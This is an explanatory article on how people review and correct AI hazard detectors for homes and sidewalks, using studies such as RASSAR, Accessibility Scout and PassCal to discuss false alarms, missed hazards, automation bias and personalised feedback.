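# Human review of AI hazard detection: correcting false alarms, adding missed hazards and retraining the detector

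## What does it mean to correct a hazard detector?

A hazard detector is an AI system that examines photographs, video or sensor readings and flags things that could injure people or block their access. Some detectors look for loose rugs and missing grab bars in homes, some for street corners without a curb ramp, and some for guns in security camera footage. All of them make mistakes, so designers often have a human reviewer check the flags, remove the wrong ones and add hazards the detector missed. The reviewer may be a resident, a volunteer or a professional. Some systems also use these corrections to retrain the detector.

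RASSAR, an experimental phone app from the University of Washington, scans homes for hazards, measuring furniture with a laser sensor and identifying small objects with the camera. It might mistake a condiment bottle for medicine, or fail to flag a counter whose height is outside the 28 to 34 inches its rules allow for wheelchair users. In *RASSAR*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded both kinds of mistake when they scanned ten homes three times each. Of the app's 37 medicine flags, 18 were wrong. Over the thirty scans, it also missed 39 of the 42 counter-height problems it should have reported, because the Apple software that maps the room kept labelling kitchen counters as storage units, so the app didn't apply its counter-height rule to them.

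### Errors of the machine, errors of the reviewer

The flag on the condiment bottle is a false positive, or false alarm, because there is no hazard there. The unflagged counter is a false negative, or miss, because the detector didn't flag a real hazard. Two ratios measure these errors. Precision is the share of flags that mark real hazards, and recall is the share of real hazards that the detector flags. For medicine, RASSAR's precision was 51% and its recall was about 90%. For counter height, its precision was 75%, with three of four flags correct, but its recall was 7%.

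Both ratios need an answer key, called ground truth. For the ten homes, a researcher inspected and measured each space by hand against the app's rubric, the written rules on which objects, sizes and positions count as a hazard, and for whom. In an earlier test, Su, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Semi-automatic Detection and Localization of Indoor Accessibility Issues*, created the key by planting 21 problems and 10 harmless decoys in one apartment. Either way, the key is only as good as the rubric. A 35-inch-high counter counts as a hazard because the rubric's limit is 34 inches, even if the person who cooks there disagrees.

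False alarms are easier for a reviewer to catch than misses, because a false alarm appears on the screen and a miss does not. In the apartment test, the app's precision was 9 points lower in near darkness than in a well-lit scan, and its recall was 67 points lower. The person holding the phone would have seen a shorter list of warnings, most of them correct, with nothing to show how many hazards the app had missed.

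Reviewers also make mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated systems "without sufficient scrutiny of their outputs". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, reproduces a more formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A commission error is wrongly following the machine's output, as when the resident accepts the medicine warning and locks the soy sauce in a cabinet. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine failed to detect it, as when the resident reads a report with no warning about the counters and concludes that they are fine.

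Researchers define commission errors differently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, reserves the term for people who follow wrong advice despite having contradictory information. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with 120 medical students, counted any false alert that a student accepted. Under the broader definition, a resident who cannot read the label on the bottle and one who has read "soy sauce" on it both commit the same error if they keep the flag. A sharper picture would help only the first resident, so it helps to know which definition a study used before drawing design advice from it.

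### Three corrections and two effects

The 2022 workshop paper on RASSAR contains an early statement of what reviewers might do. Under the heading "What is semi-automatic?", Su and colleagues noted that AccessiBe and AudioEye, companies that claim their tools automatically find and fix accessibility faults on websites, had both been criticised for overclaiming. They thought tools for physical spaces might draw the same criticism. They wanted to build a "human+AI system" in which users would correct false positives, add training data for false negatives and learn about potential hazards. For this, the prototype offered only a pop-up in which users could confirm or disagree with a warning, and the paper left the combination of human and machine judgement to future work.

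That proposal uses correction for false alarms and training data for misses, but both kinds of error can be handled both ways. A deleted false alarm can also serve as training data, as an example of something that isn't medicine, and a hazard that a reviewer adds improves the current report even if no one trains on it. It helps to distinguish what the reviewer does from what happens as a result.

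Reviewers can remove a flag, add a hazard, or change the rule the detector uses to decide. *Accessibility Scout* (Huang, Froehlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that allows all three. It uses a large language model to look for obstacles in photographs of buildings. In the paper's example, an imagined wheelchair user named Alexandria reviews a picture of a rental bathroom. She goes through the flags one at a time and judges whether each is a concern for her, as the soap dispenser at the back of the counter is. She also notices a high electrical outlet that the system missed and types it in as a new concern. The system then adds a line about outlets beyond her reach to her user model, a stored description of her abilities and preferences that she can read and comment on.

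Adding a hazard takes more effort than removing a flag, which takes a tap. The reviewer must first notice the hazard without help and then describe it, and they can only notice what they already know to be a hazard. One participant in the 2024 RASSAR study said, "I would never know that the throw rug could be an issue". This makes the educational part of the 2022 proposal more important, because a resident who has learned from correct flags that rugs trip people may spot the next rug when the app does not.

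A correction can repair the current report and can also change what the detector flags in later ones, but a system may do only the first. In RASSAR, deleting the medicine warning clears it from the scan. The object recogniser behind the warning learned from a fixed set of 2,533 images, and Su and colleagues describe no way for a deletion to reach it, so a later scan of the same kitchen may well flag the same bottle again. The delete button doesn't indicate this, and users may assume that their deletions do affect later scans. When the team asked 18 people how they would like to report errors, 15 preferred a system that learned their needs over time.

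Accessibility Scout carries corrections forward without retraining its language model. It includes Alexandria's user model in the instructions it sends to the language model, so her next scan takes account of high outlets. Her corrections don't affect other people's scans of the same bathroom. By contrast, retraining changes the detector's parameters and affects everyone who uses the new version, which makes a good correction more valuable and a bad one more harmful.

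The right correction depends on why the detector went wrong. RASSAR keeps its rubric in an editable text file, so raising the upper limit for counters from 34 inches to 36 would change every later scan that used the file, with no retraining. That edit would suit a user who is comfortable at a 35-inch counter. It would not fix the missed counters in the ten homes, where the rule was correct but never ran because the counters were labelled "storage". Changing a height limit also wouldn't help the detector distinguish condiments from medicines. Those two failures require better recognition, through new training examples or a different recogniser. Until then, the reviewer can only correct each report by hand.

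### What review of flags does to precision and recall

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 items, of which 20 are hazards. With a recall of 90%, it flags 18 of the hazards. It also flags 5% of the 980 safe items, which adds 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 27%, although it correctly leaves 95% of safe items unflagged.

The cause is the rarity of hazards. If *p* is the share of items that are hazards, *r* the recall and *f* the share of safe items that the detector flags, then

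precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 200 of the 1,000 items were hazards instead of 20, the same detector would raise 180 true flags and 40 false ones, and its precision would be 82%. Precision measured on a test set with many hazards therefore overstates the detector's precision in an ordinary home.

Suppose a reviewer checks the 67 flags and rejects 80% of the false ones and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. On average, 9.8 false flags and 16.2 true ones remain.

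| | Hazards on the list | False flags on the list | Hazards not on the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% | 90% |
| After this reviewer | 16.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 62% | 81% |
| After a reviewer who makes no mistakes | 18 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 90% |

Precision more than doubles, which makes the list far more usable, but recall falls and the number of hazards missing from the list nearly doubles. Checking flags cannot raise recall, however skilled the reviewer is. If the detector's original recall is *r* and the reviewer keeps a share *k* of the true flags, recall after review is *k* × *r*, which cannot exceed *r* because *k* is at most 1.

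This reviewer removes 39.2 false flags but also dismisses 1.8 real hazards, which is about 22 false alarms avoided for each hazard lost. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. Many people would accept it for rugs and drawer handles, but they might not for a gun at a school door.

To raise recall, a reviewer has to search the items the detector didn't flag. In the example, there are 933 of these with two hazards among them, or about one in 467. A reviewer who found one of the two would raise recall from 81% to 86%. To restore the original 90%, the reviewer would have to find nine in ten of the hazards the detector missed, just to make up for the true flags rejected by mistake. Selective review, which means checking only what the detector flagged, leaves out this search.

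How much that matters depends on whether a detector tends to raise false alarms or miss hazards, and recent tests have found detectors that do badly in each way. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested two small open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 355 pairs of construction scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in how close a worker was to an excavator. When the worker was at a safe distance, one model called 74% of the scenes hazardous and the other called all of them hazardous. Both models had registered the distance, which Zhou could read from their internal states, but the presence of a worker and an excavator together counted for 2.4 and 3.2 times as much in their hazard scores. A reviewer who rejects false flags can help a lot here, but with the model that flagged every safe scene, the reviewer has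 to do all the work of telling safe scenes from dangerous ones.

Home inspection has the opposite problem of missed hazards. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models that move through simulated homes and report fire, shock, trip, falling-object and child-safety hazards. In the benchmark's 2026 revision, the best overall scorer, Seed-2.0-Pro, had 41% precision and 30% recall, while a human inspector scored 98% on both for a sample of the tasks. Newer models may do better. If a resident checked all of Seed-2.0-Pro's flags and correctly removed every false alarm, precision would rise to 100%, but the report would still miss 70% of the hazards.

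Training can raise a detector's recall, which checking its flags cannot do. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on about 3,000 inspection runs through other simulated homes, and its recall in the test homes rose from 12% to 37%. Annotators had marked the possible hazard locations in the training rooms beforehand, whether or not any model would have flagged them, whereas a file of deleted flags includes only locations that a model did flag.

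## How do home-scanning tools let residents confirm or remove hazards?

RASSAR lets residents confirm or delete a warning. Su and colleagues developed the app between 2022 and 2024, trying a prototype in one apartment and then testing a revised version in ten homes. They also released the code and the training images. They still describe it on the project page as a proof-of-concept prototype, and the latest entry there is a conference talk from May 2024. The design is older, but the team documented each step between the camera and the warning, so readers can see which errors a resident can catch and which never appear on the screen.

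### From a scan to a warning

The resident first chooses whom the scan is for: wheelchair users, people who are blind or have low vision, young children, older adults, or several of these groups. The resident then walks through the room holding up an iPhone with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Apple's RoomPlan software combines the distances with the camera picture to build a three-dimensional model in which each wall, door and piece of furniture has a label, a size and a position. The version the team used had 14 labels, including "table", "bed" and "storage" but not "counter", which is probably why it labelled most kitchen counters as storage.

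RoomPlan leaves out small objects, so the team trained a second detector to find nine types: door handles, electric sockets, grab bars, knives, medication, rugs, scissors, smoke alarms and light switches. The detector is a version of YOLOv5, an open-source model that draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a confidence score. The first author drew 3,943 boxes by hand on the training images. About a third of the images came from a public dataset and the rest from Bing searches. The detector has to run continuously while the resident walks around, so the team chose a medium-sized model. A larger one was slightly more accurate but took almost twice as long per image.

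To locate a detected object in the room, the app projects a line from the camera through the centre of the object's box in the image until the line meets a surface. It accepts the object only after five such readings within 0.3 metres of one another, with a confidence score above 0.65. These thresholds filter out many brief mistakes, but they do little about a condiment bottle that looks like medicine from every angle, because consistent readings confirm only the object's position, not its label. They can also filter out a real hazard that the camera passed too quickly, without the resident knowing that the app had nearly detected it.

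The app then checks the objects it has found against its rubric of 20 rules. Su and colleagues drew the rules from US accessibility standards, a housing design manual and a home safety checklist for older people, and adjusted them after interviews. The rules fall into four groups, and a resident would need to check each group differently.

| Type of issue | Rules | Example | How a resident could check a warning |
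|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 5 | A doorway should be more than 32 inches wide | Measure it |
| Position of an object | 8 | A light switch should be 15 to 48 inches from the floor | Measure it |
| Risky object present | 4 | Scissors should not be within a child's reach | Look at the object |
| Safety aid missing | 3 | There should be a grab bar near the toilet | Look around the fixture |

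The team stores the rules in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. The entry for counters gives the affected group (wheelchair users), the permitted range, the warning text, an explanation, a suggested remedy and the rule's sources. An entry can also refer to a second object, as in the bathtub rule, which checks for a grab bar within 27 inches of the tub.

When a rule checks for a missing safety aid, recognition errors have the opposite of their usual effect. If the detector overlooks a grab bar, the app may falsely warn that there is none. If it mistakes a drawer handle for a grab bar, as happened in the ten-home test, the app may fail to warn that a bar is missing. It may also falsely warn that the bar is at the wrong height. The resident can delete that false warning, but the app would not necessarily then warn that a grab bar is missing.

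### Confirm and delete

When the app detects an issue, it places an icon over it in the live camera view. Tapping the icon opens an explanation and a recommended remedy, with buttons to confirm or delete the issue. After the scan, the app shows a rotatable model of the rooms with the issues in red. The resident can delete more issues there and export the results as a file.

Su and colleagues intended the delete button both for detections that are wrong and for real issues that don't matter to that user. They describe no way for the user to indicate which applies. A resident may delete a rug warning because the "rug" is actually a bed sheet, or because they want to keep the rug. Either way, the report now suits the resident, but anyone who later used the deletion as training data would need to know the reason.

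Before building this version, the team interviewed 18 people, including wheelchair users, blind and low-vision people, parents of young children, older adults, caregivers, and occupational therapists, who help people manage daily activities and often inspect homes for hazards. The interviews averaged 52 minutes, and all but one took place over Zoom. Participants watched videos of the prototype scanning an apartment, then looked at mock-ups of possible features. The mock-ups showed three options for reporting errors: manually cancelling a wrong detection, manually adding a missed one, or having the system learn.

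Fifteen of the 18 participants preferred a system that learned their needs over time, but they were judging a drawing and had not used such a system. The study shows that people wanted to avoid repeating corrections, but it can't tell us how many corrections they would have made or whether the app would have learned the right thing from those corrections.

The 2024 version lets users confirm or delete detected hazards, so they can correct false alarms. The paper describes no retraining from either action and no button for adding a hazard the app missed. Users can add a new type of issue by editing the JSON file, but this does not add a specific missed hazard, such as an overlooked counter, to the list.

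For the summary screen, ten of the 18 participants wanted a list of issues to review after the scan, and nine wanted an interactive 3D model. The team built the model, with a short count of issues by category. In a later study with six participants, three again asked for a list. One of them, who was legally blind, had completed the scan with audio prompts but rated the usefulness of the results 1 out of 7 because the summary was not accessible enough. Screen readers handle lists better than 3D models, so the format affected whether he could review the results.

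### Accuracy in real homes

In the ten-home test, the first author scanned each of seven apartments and three houses three times. The app's precision averaged 86% and its recall 83%. A scan took about 100 seconds, while a manual inspection took about ten minutes.

Results for some objects were much worse in the homes than on test photographs. The small-object detector's precision for medication was 83% on images held back from training, but the precision of medication warnings in the ten homes was 51%. For rugs, the figures were 97% and 96%. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, which the team had gathered to show the nine object types, so they probably contained fewer look-alike bottles than a real kitchen does. A developer who relied on the photograph test would have underestimated how many medication warnings residents would need to delete.

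Repeated scans of the same home did not always agree. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average was 0.64, but individual homes ranged from −0.05 to 1. In the home with the lowest score, one scan found all seven hazards and the other two missed one each. A second scan can therefore recover some misses with little effort, but it would not have helped much with the kitchen counters, which the software mislabelled in nearly every scan.

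The six-participant study tested the app with its intended users. Two researchers visited each home, inspected the rooms themselves, gave a brief tutorial and then watched the participant scan alone. Average precision fell to 79% and recall to 73%. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of operator. This is plausible, but the homes were also different. Some participants kept the phone upright and missed hazards on the floor.

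The 2022 test by Su and colleagues gives a better idea of how much scanning technique matters, because the apartment and its planted hazards stayed the same. At medium speed in a tidy, well-lit apartment, the prototype found 93% of the hazards. When the researcher finished within a minute without pausing over objects, it found only 42%, although 91.5% of its detections were still correct. (The results table lists 8.0 false positives per fast scan, but this is probably a misplaced decimal point, since 8.6 correct detections and 0.8 false positives would give the stated 91.5%.) Clutter had a smaller effect. The prototype found 77% of the hazards in a messy apartment and 63% in a very messy one.

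Residents can improve the report a lot before any warning appears by turning on the lights, moving slowly and pointing the phone at the floor. Deleting false alarms afterwards can't make up for a hurried scan. A brief prompt such as "you have not scanned the floor" might help more than a better delete button. One participant asked for prompts like this.

Participants had little sense of what the app had missed. Unlike the researchers, they had no full inspection to compare its list with. All six rated its detection performance at 5 or more out of 7. The new parents in one home gave it a 5, even though it found only 46% of the hazards there.

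Neither study measured how well people corrected errors. The precision and recall figures compare the app's detections with the researchers' inspections, so they show how much correction a resident would have to do. The team did not report how many false warnings participants deleted, how many correct ones they deleted by mistake, or whether anyone noticed a missing hazard.

### How much could perfect corrections improve the report?

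For the ten homes, Su and colleagues give separate counts for 13 common types of issue. Across all thirty scans, these total 323 correct warnings, 47 false alarms and 67 missed hazards. An average scan therefore produced about 12 warnings for these issues. At most, corrections could remove the one or two that were false and add the roughly two hazards that the scan missed.

Suppose that residents deleted every false alarm and no correct warnings, and then also added the 39 counter-height problems that the app had missed.

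| | Hazards on the list | False alarms | Hazards missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App alone | 323 | 47 | 67 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Every false alarm deleted | 323 | 0 | 67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 39 missed counter problems also added | 362 | 0 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The 2024 version lets residents delete flagged hazards but not add missed ones. In the earlier worked example, deleting false alarms improves only precision, while adding one type of missed hazard raises recall by ten points.

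Adding the missed counters would take less work than one might expect from the count of 39, because each home was scanned three times. The 42 counter problems counted were 14 distinct problems, or about one or two per home. The app could show every wheelchair user a fixed reminder: "This app often misses kitchen counters. Please measure yours." This would require a record of where the app usually fails, but no improvement in recognition. A reminder would work less well for scattered misses, such as the occasional table or grab bar, because a resident would have to recheck most of the home to find them.

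False alarms were also concentrated in a few categories, with medication, knives, table heights and grab-bar heights producing 41 of the 47. A resident can settle most medication and knife warnings by looking, but checking a table height requires a tape measure. If the resident trusts the phone's measurement instead, confirming the warning adds no new evidence.

The team also traced the errors to their causes, counting 128 in all, slightly more than the 114 in the 13-issue table. The small-object detector mislabelled objects in 55 cases. RoomPlan did so in 42, and its wrong measurements and missed objects caused another 24 errors. The remaining seven came from small objects the detector overlooked and from faults in locating objects in the room.

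The two main causes need different remedies. Mislabelled small objects usually led to false alarms, which residents can delete, while mislabelled furniture tended to hide hazards, as it did with the counters. The team planned to train its own detector on furniture so that it could override RoomPlan's labels. Until then, letting residents relabel objects would have been useful. If a resident could change "storage" to "counter", the app could apply the height rule to a measurement it may already have.

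### Do newer models need less correction?

RASSAR recognises a fixed set of objects and applies written rules. Newer vision-language models can describe hazards in a picture that no written rule covers, such as a phone left in a sink. Tests published in 2026 suggest that these models still need correction.

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed six types of hazard in simulated kitchens, including lit stoves and metal objects in microwaves. They showed the scenes to eleven models and asked each to identify any hazard. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 52.5% of the hazards from images alone and 92.5% when the researchers added a text description of the objects and their states. Its errors on images apparently came mostly from failing to recognize the objects or their states, rather than from misjudging which situations were dangerous.

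From images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every fire hazard but only 29.4% of fall and trip hazards, which matter most to many older residents. Because of the cost, the team tested this model on only 100 examples, so the figures for individual categories are based on very few scenes.

The false alarms were worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reporting a hazard in 94.2% of the scenes where the researchers had planted none. Some of these reports may have been reasonable, since a simulated kitchen can contain risks that nobody planted, but others were not. In one error the team reviewed, a model warned that a kettle might fall onto a hot stove, although the stove was off and some distance away. The model with the fewest false alarms, a small version of Qwen 3 VL, still reported hazards in 46% of the safe scenes and identified only 11% of the real hazards.

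This seems to conflict with the home-inspection benchmark by Yao and colleagues, in which models reported too few hazards. The tasks may explain the difference. Torres-Fonseca's team asked about each scene, "Is there a safety hazard in this scene?", which may encourage models to answer yes. In the inspection benchmark, a model moved through the home and chose where to look and when to report something. If that explanation is right, an app that asks a model about every photograph will leave residents with many warnings to delete, while one that lets a model explore freely will leave them with more hazards to find themselves. A developer would need to test the exact prompt and procedure that residents will use, because the model may report more or fewer hazards in a benchmark with a different set-up.

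Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, tested a different skill, recognising when a household robot is about to do something dangerous. They used 438 short videos, all of which contained a hazard. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 94% of the videos, but in 67% of them the alarm came before any visible sign of danger. GPT-5.1 raised an alarm in 75% of the videos, and in 38% of them it came too early in the same way. The overall score is higher when warnings come in time to prevent harm but not prematurely, and the best model scored 28 out of 100.

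A model that raises constant alarms can look good on a test made up only of hazardous videos. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes for robots, therefore also reports how often models complete the task in safe versions of the scenes. Its scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, all released in 2025, are probably out of date because stronger models have come out since, but tests still need to include safe scenes.

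A model can reduce the resident's work by checking its own suggestions first. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a set of questions about household hazards. GPT-4o described what was visible in a picture without judging it, then proposed many possible hazards. It then checked each one against the visible evidence, to avoid flagging every cable, kitchen appliance or cluttered shelf. Human auditors checked the results. Proposing many hazards matters because the later checks, like a resident's delete button, can only remove candidates.

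The team tested 22 models on 1,707 questions and concluded that current models do not assess household hazards reliably. Training on the new data raised scores by up to 18.3 points. The training set included many ordinary rooms so that models would not learn to report a hazard in every picture.

*Leveraging Multimodal Large Language Models for Fall Risk Reduction in Older Adults* (Do, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system based on Google's Gemini models on 27 photographs of homes. The system suggested ways to prevent falls and edited the photographs to show the changes. In 54 assessments, raters never judged the advice unsafe, but in six (11%) they found that the edited picture was implausible or introduced a new hazard. The team did not compare the advice with a professional's inspection of the same homes, so the study did not measure how many fall hazards the system missed. The edited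 pictures could still help residents review suggestions, since they can see what a grab bar would look like before deciding whether to accept it.

### Why residents may reject a correct warning

Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Barriers to Home Safety Assessment Adoption in Older Adults*, cite evidence that home safety visits by occupational therapists reduce falls by up to 36%, and a randomised trial of 842 households in which a package of changes, including handrails, grab bars and better lighting, cut fall injuries by 26%. Yet few people take up home safety assessments. To find out why, the team interviewed 28 people in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2021. Only three were older adults. The others were mostly clinicians, researchers and people who ran programmes for older people, so much of the evidence about older adults' feelings is second-hand.

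Some barriers were practical. Interviewees described older adults who did not want a stranger in their home, especially during the pandemic, and therapists who might drive two hours each way to inspect a single rural house. A phone app could help with both. Other barriers were emotional, and an app would not remove them. A geriatrician said that a therapist's visit reminds patients of their mortality. One older woman disliked her grey grab bars because they reminded her of a hospital room. Another interviewee had refused to install a grab bar despite months of urging from the family, saying, "I just don't like the way it looks in my home."

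These reactions matter for the design of a delete button, because the resident who reviews a warning also has to live with the remedy. Someone who dislikes grab bars may delete a correct warning that one is missing. That may be a reasonable decision about their own home, but the app removes the warning as if it were a false alarm, and a relative or therapist who reads the report later won't see it. An app could offer a separate option, such as "I know about this and don't want to change it", which would keep the hazard in the report and respect the resident's choice.

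Lee and colleagues recommend that assessment tools be easy to customise and let users give direct feedback. They also suggest that residents could send photographs of their rooms to licensed occupational therapists, and that computer vision could eventually do some of this work. A therapist would recognise hazards that the resident had never thought about and would have no attachment to the resident's belongings, but could check only what the resident chose to photograph.

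## What if the detector is right about the room but wrong about the person?

One of the six people who tried RASSAR at home was a manual wheelchair user. The app checked her house against its rubric and listed a series of problems. "My house is very usable to me, but in RASSAR's head, it wasn't," she told Su and colleagues. She rated the app's detection performance 6 out of 7 but the usefulness of its results 4. She apparently accepted most of what it found but disagreed about whether it mattered.

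The detector can be right that a counter is below the height limit when the resident wants it low. The warning then doesn't match the resident's needs, and measuring the counter won't reveal the problem. A warning about a rug that isn't there is instead a factual error, which anyone standing in the room could confirm.

Such mismatches may not show up in accuracy scores. The researchers scored this resident's scan against the app's rubric, so a correctly measured problem counted as a true hazard even if it caused her no trouble. Precision was 74% by that measure and would probably have been lower if judged by her own needs. Fixed standards can also rule out places that would work for a particular person. One of the study's wheelchair users had found that an ordinary hotel room suited her well when the accessible rooms had sold out.

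The fit between a home and its resident also seems to matter for injuries. In *Person–environment fit predicts falls in older adults*, Iwarsson, Horstmann and colleagues studied 834 people aged 75 to 89 who lived alone. Fit predicted their indoor falls better than a count of hazards did, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether home hazards lead to falls. Nobody had yet tested whether changes chosen for fit prevent more falls than changes chosen from a checklist. *A need to improve the assessment of environmental hazards for falls*, a review of home assessments, found that almost no studies adapted their hazard lists to participants' needs.

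### How Accessibility Scout learns about a user

Huang and colleagues designed Accessibility Scout to tailor its warnings to one person. The user supplies a photograph, a short description of the place and what they intend to do there. If the user plans to go on a date at a restaurant, the language model lists tasks such as dining, reading the menu and chatting. It then breaks each task into subtasks and identifies where each is likely to happen and what movements it requires, such as sitting down at a table. The team chose this approach because the wheelchair users they interviewed judged places by what they planned to do in them.

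A separate image model divides the photograph into numbered regions. For each task, the language model receives the numbered photograph, the subtasks and the user model, and returns a list of concerns. Each concern has a name, a reason and the number of a region, which the interface highlights. Two tasks can produce the same concern, so the software merges concerns with very similar descriptions.

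The user model is a JSON file of short entries. An entry names a movement, such as climbing stairs, and records how the user's condition affects it, whether the movement is common in daily life and which part of the body it involves. Entries can also record preferences, such as a liking for quiet places. Users can start the file by describing themselves in ordinary language or by marking problems in pictures.

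After a scan, the user judges each concern and adds any the system missed, as Alexandria did with the high outlet. When they press "Save and Update User Model", the language model uses their feedback to revise the file for the next scan.

This feedback changes the language model's input, not its weights (the internal numbers set by training). Because the entries describe a person, they are poorly suited to correcting the model's mistakes about what is in a room. If the model wrongly detects a television remote in a hotel room, an entry about the user's reach won't prevent that error. The update might even record that remotes are no trouble for this user, when the user only meant that there was no remote.

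The language model's instructions make factual errors harder to recognise. They require it to report only concerns it is certain about and to avoid words such as "may" and "potentially", so it words a guess as confidently as a warning about an obvious flight of stairs.

### What the tests of Accessibility Scout measured

Huang's team first checked the system's facts by giving it an empty user model and 500 photographs of places such as restaurants, shops and hotels. Of the 3,590 concerns it raised, evaluators found 237 (6.6%) that referred to something absent from the picture or misidentified something in it. Imaginary checkout counters and television remotes were common. The evaluators didn't judge whether an object was "too high", because that depends on the user, and they didn't count missed hazards. The system used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a current model might well make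 fewer factual errors.

Ten people, seven of whom used a wheelchair at least some of the time, then took part in a blind comparison. Each spent about an hour correcting scans of 15 pictures. The system scanned 15 more pictures twice, once with the person's user model and once with an empty one. Participants rated how useful it would be to know about each concern before a visit, without knowing which scan it came from.

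Concerns that appeared only in the personalised scans averaged 4.68 out of 7, and those that appeared only in the generic scans averaged 3.35. When a concern appeared in both scans, the personalised description scored 4.72 and the generic one 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The benefit came from choosing different concerns, and rewording shared concerns for the user added little. One participant said that the word "walker" worked like an alarm bell, and another didn't want the system to draw conclusions for her.

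The personalised scans left out some concerns that the generic scans found. These concerns had a low average rating, but the ratings varied widely (standard deviation 2.24), so participants must have rated some of them well above the middle of the scale. The personalised scans therefore missed some warnings that people would have wanted. Some of these omissions may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

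The comparison can't show how much the hour of corrections contributed, because the personalised scans also drew on each participant's written self-description. In the team's earlier interviews, six wheelchair users compared scans made with and without a short self-description. They preferred the personalised version in 12 of 23 comparisons and the generic version in three, and had no preference in eight. A sentence or two about the user may provide much of the benefit before the user corrects anything.

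The study is also weak evidence on whether users catch factual errors, because the team removed the hallucinated concerns it had found before showing participants the results. Several participants said that being able to check the system made them trust it more, which could be a problem if they don't catch its mistakes.

### People with the same mobility aid disagree

A simpler way to personalise a detector is to apply one set of rules to everyone in a group, as RASSAR does when someone selects "wheelchair user". *Accessibility for Whom?* (Li, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sidewalk barriers, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. People who used canes, walkers, scooters, and manual or motorised wheelchairs looked at 52 pictures and said whether they felt confident about passing each barrier. Scooter users judged 46% of the barriers impassable, and cane users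 28%. Yet when people compared similar barriers, all the groups ranked them in much the same order of difficulty.

*Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 8,883 of these answers, from 135 people judging 50 of the pictures, and found large differences within the groups. Only 36 of 260 combinations of a picture and a mobility aid produced at least 80% agreement. For surface problems, narrow sidewalks and objects in the way, 30% to 60% of people responded in the opposite direction to their group.

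The team's method, PassCal, describes the scene first and then learns how one person responds to such scenes. A detector trained on 14,893 scenes labelled by volunteers estimates ten properties, including the type of barrier and its severity. A vision-language model adds a more general numerical summary of the picture. The person then answers "yes", "unsure" or "no" for a few sample pictures, and PassCal uses the answers to adjust its predictions for new ones:

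passability score = *w* · *x* + *d* · *s*

Here *x* is the full description of the scene, *w* is the set of weights learned from other people with the same mobility aid, *s* is the set of ten barrier properties, and *d* is this person's adjustment to the weights of those properties. A higher score makes "yes" more likely. The adjustment starts at zero, and the fitting process penalises large changes, so a few answers can't move the prediction far from the group's unless they strongly support the change. A second adjustment covers the person's style of answering, such as how readily they say "no".

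Maia's team tested the method on people and pictures it had kept out of the group model, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each of the three answers an equal chance scores 0.667.

| Basis for the prediction | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| PassCal, no answers from the person | 0.550 |
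| PassCal, eight answers | 0.479 |
| PassCal, twenty answers | 0.457 |
| How others with the same aid answered for that very picture | 0.514 |
| Vision-language model with the person's eight answers in its prompt | 0.562 |

A person's eight answers about other pictures were more informative than how 18 to 42 people with the same aid had judged the picture in question. Learning only how strict the person was in general gave 0.057 of the roughly 0.071 improvement. The improvement was more than twice the average for the quarter of people whose answers differed most from the crowd's.

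The prompted model's score is a reason for caution about systems like Accessibility Scout, which also put personal information in a prompt. Maia's team ran that comparison on a subset of its test splits, where PassCal scored 0.472, and a larger version of the prompted model did no better. The result may not carry over to Accessibility Scout, because the team prompted open models with only a person's answers, while Accessibility Scout gives GPT-4o a written account of someone's abilities. But it does show that a model can make little use of a person's feedback.

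Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, found a similar weakness when they tested seven small open models, telling each one what kind of user it was guiding. In their benchmark, a robot can go around a low barrier that is risky for a blind pedestrian and blocks a wheelchair user. The best model met all the requirements for wheelchair guidance in only 34.7% of cases. Another model met all the requirements in 43.6% of cases for blind and low-vision users but 9.2% for wheelchair users.

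PassCal can also sort scenes into "passable", "blocked" and "depends on you". With a 5% limit on the expected rate of each kind of wrong statement, eight answers raised the share of scenes it called passable or blocked from 27% to 42%. The limit counts errors as a share of all scenes, so the error rate among scenes called passable can be higher than 5%. People had answered "no" to 13.6% of those scenes, and for scooter users the figure was 29%. Maia and colleagues state that the method is not a navigation safety system. It predicts what people say about photographs, and nobody in the survey tried to cross the barriers.

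More accurate detection would help too. With eight answers, replacing the detector's ten estimates with the volunteers' own labels improved the score by 0.016, much less than the answers themselves did. But the detector recognised only two of the six missing curb ramps, and knowing a user's preferences can't make up for a barrier the system didn't detect. In *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that vision-language models had trouble with subtle surface conditions and temporary obstructions, even with expert guidance on wheelchair access.

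### When personal feedback hides a real hazard

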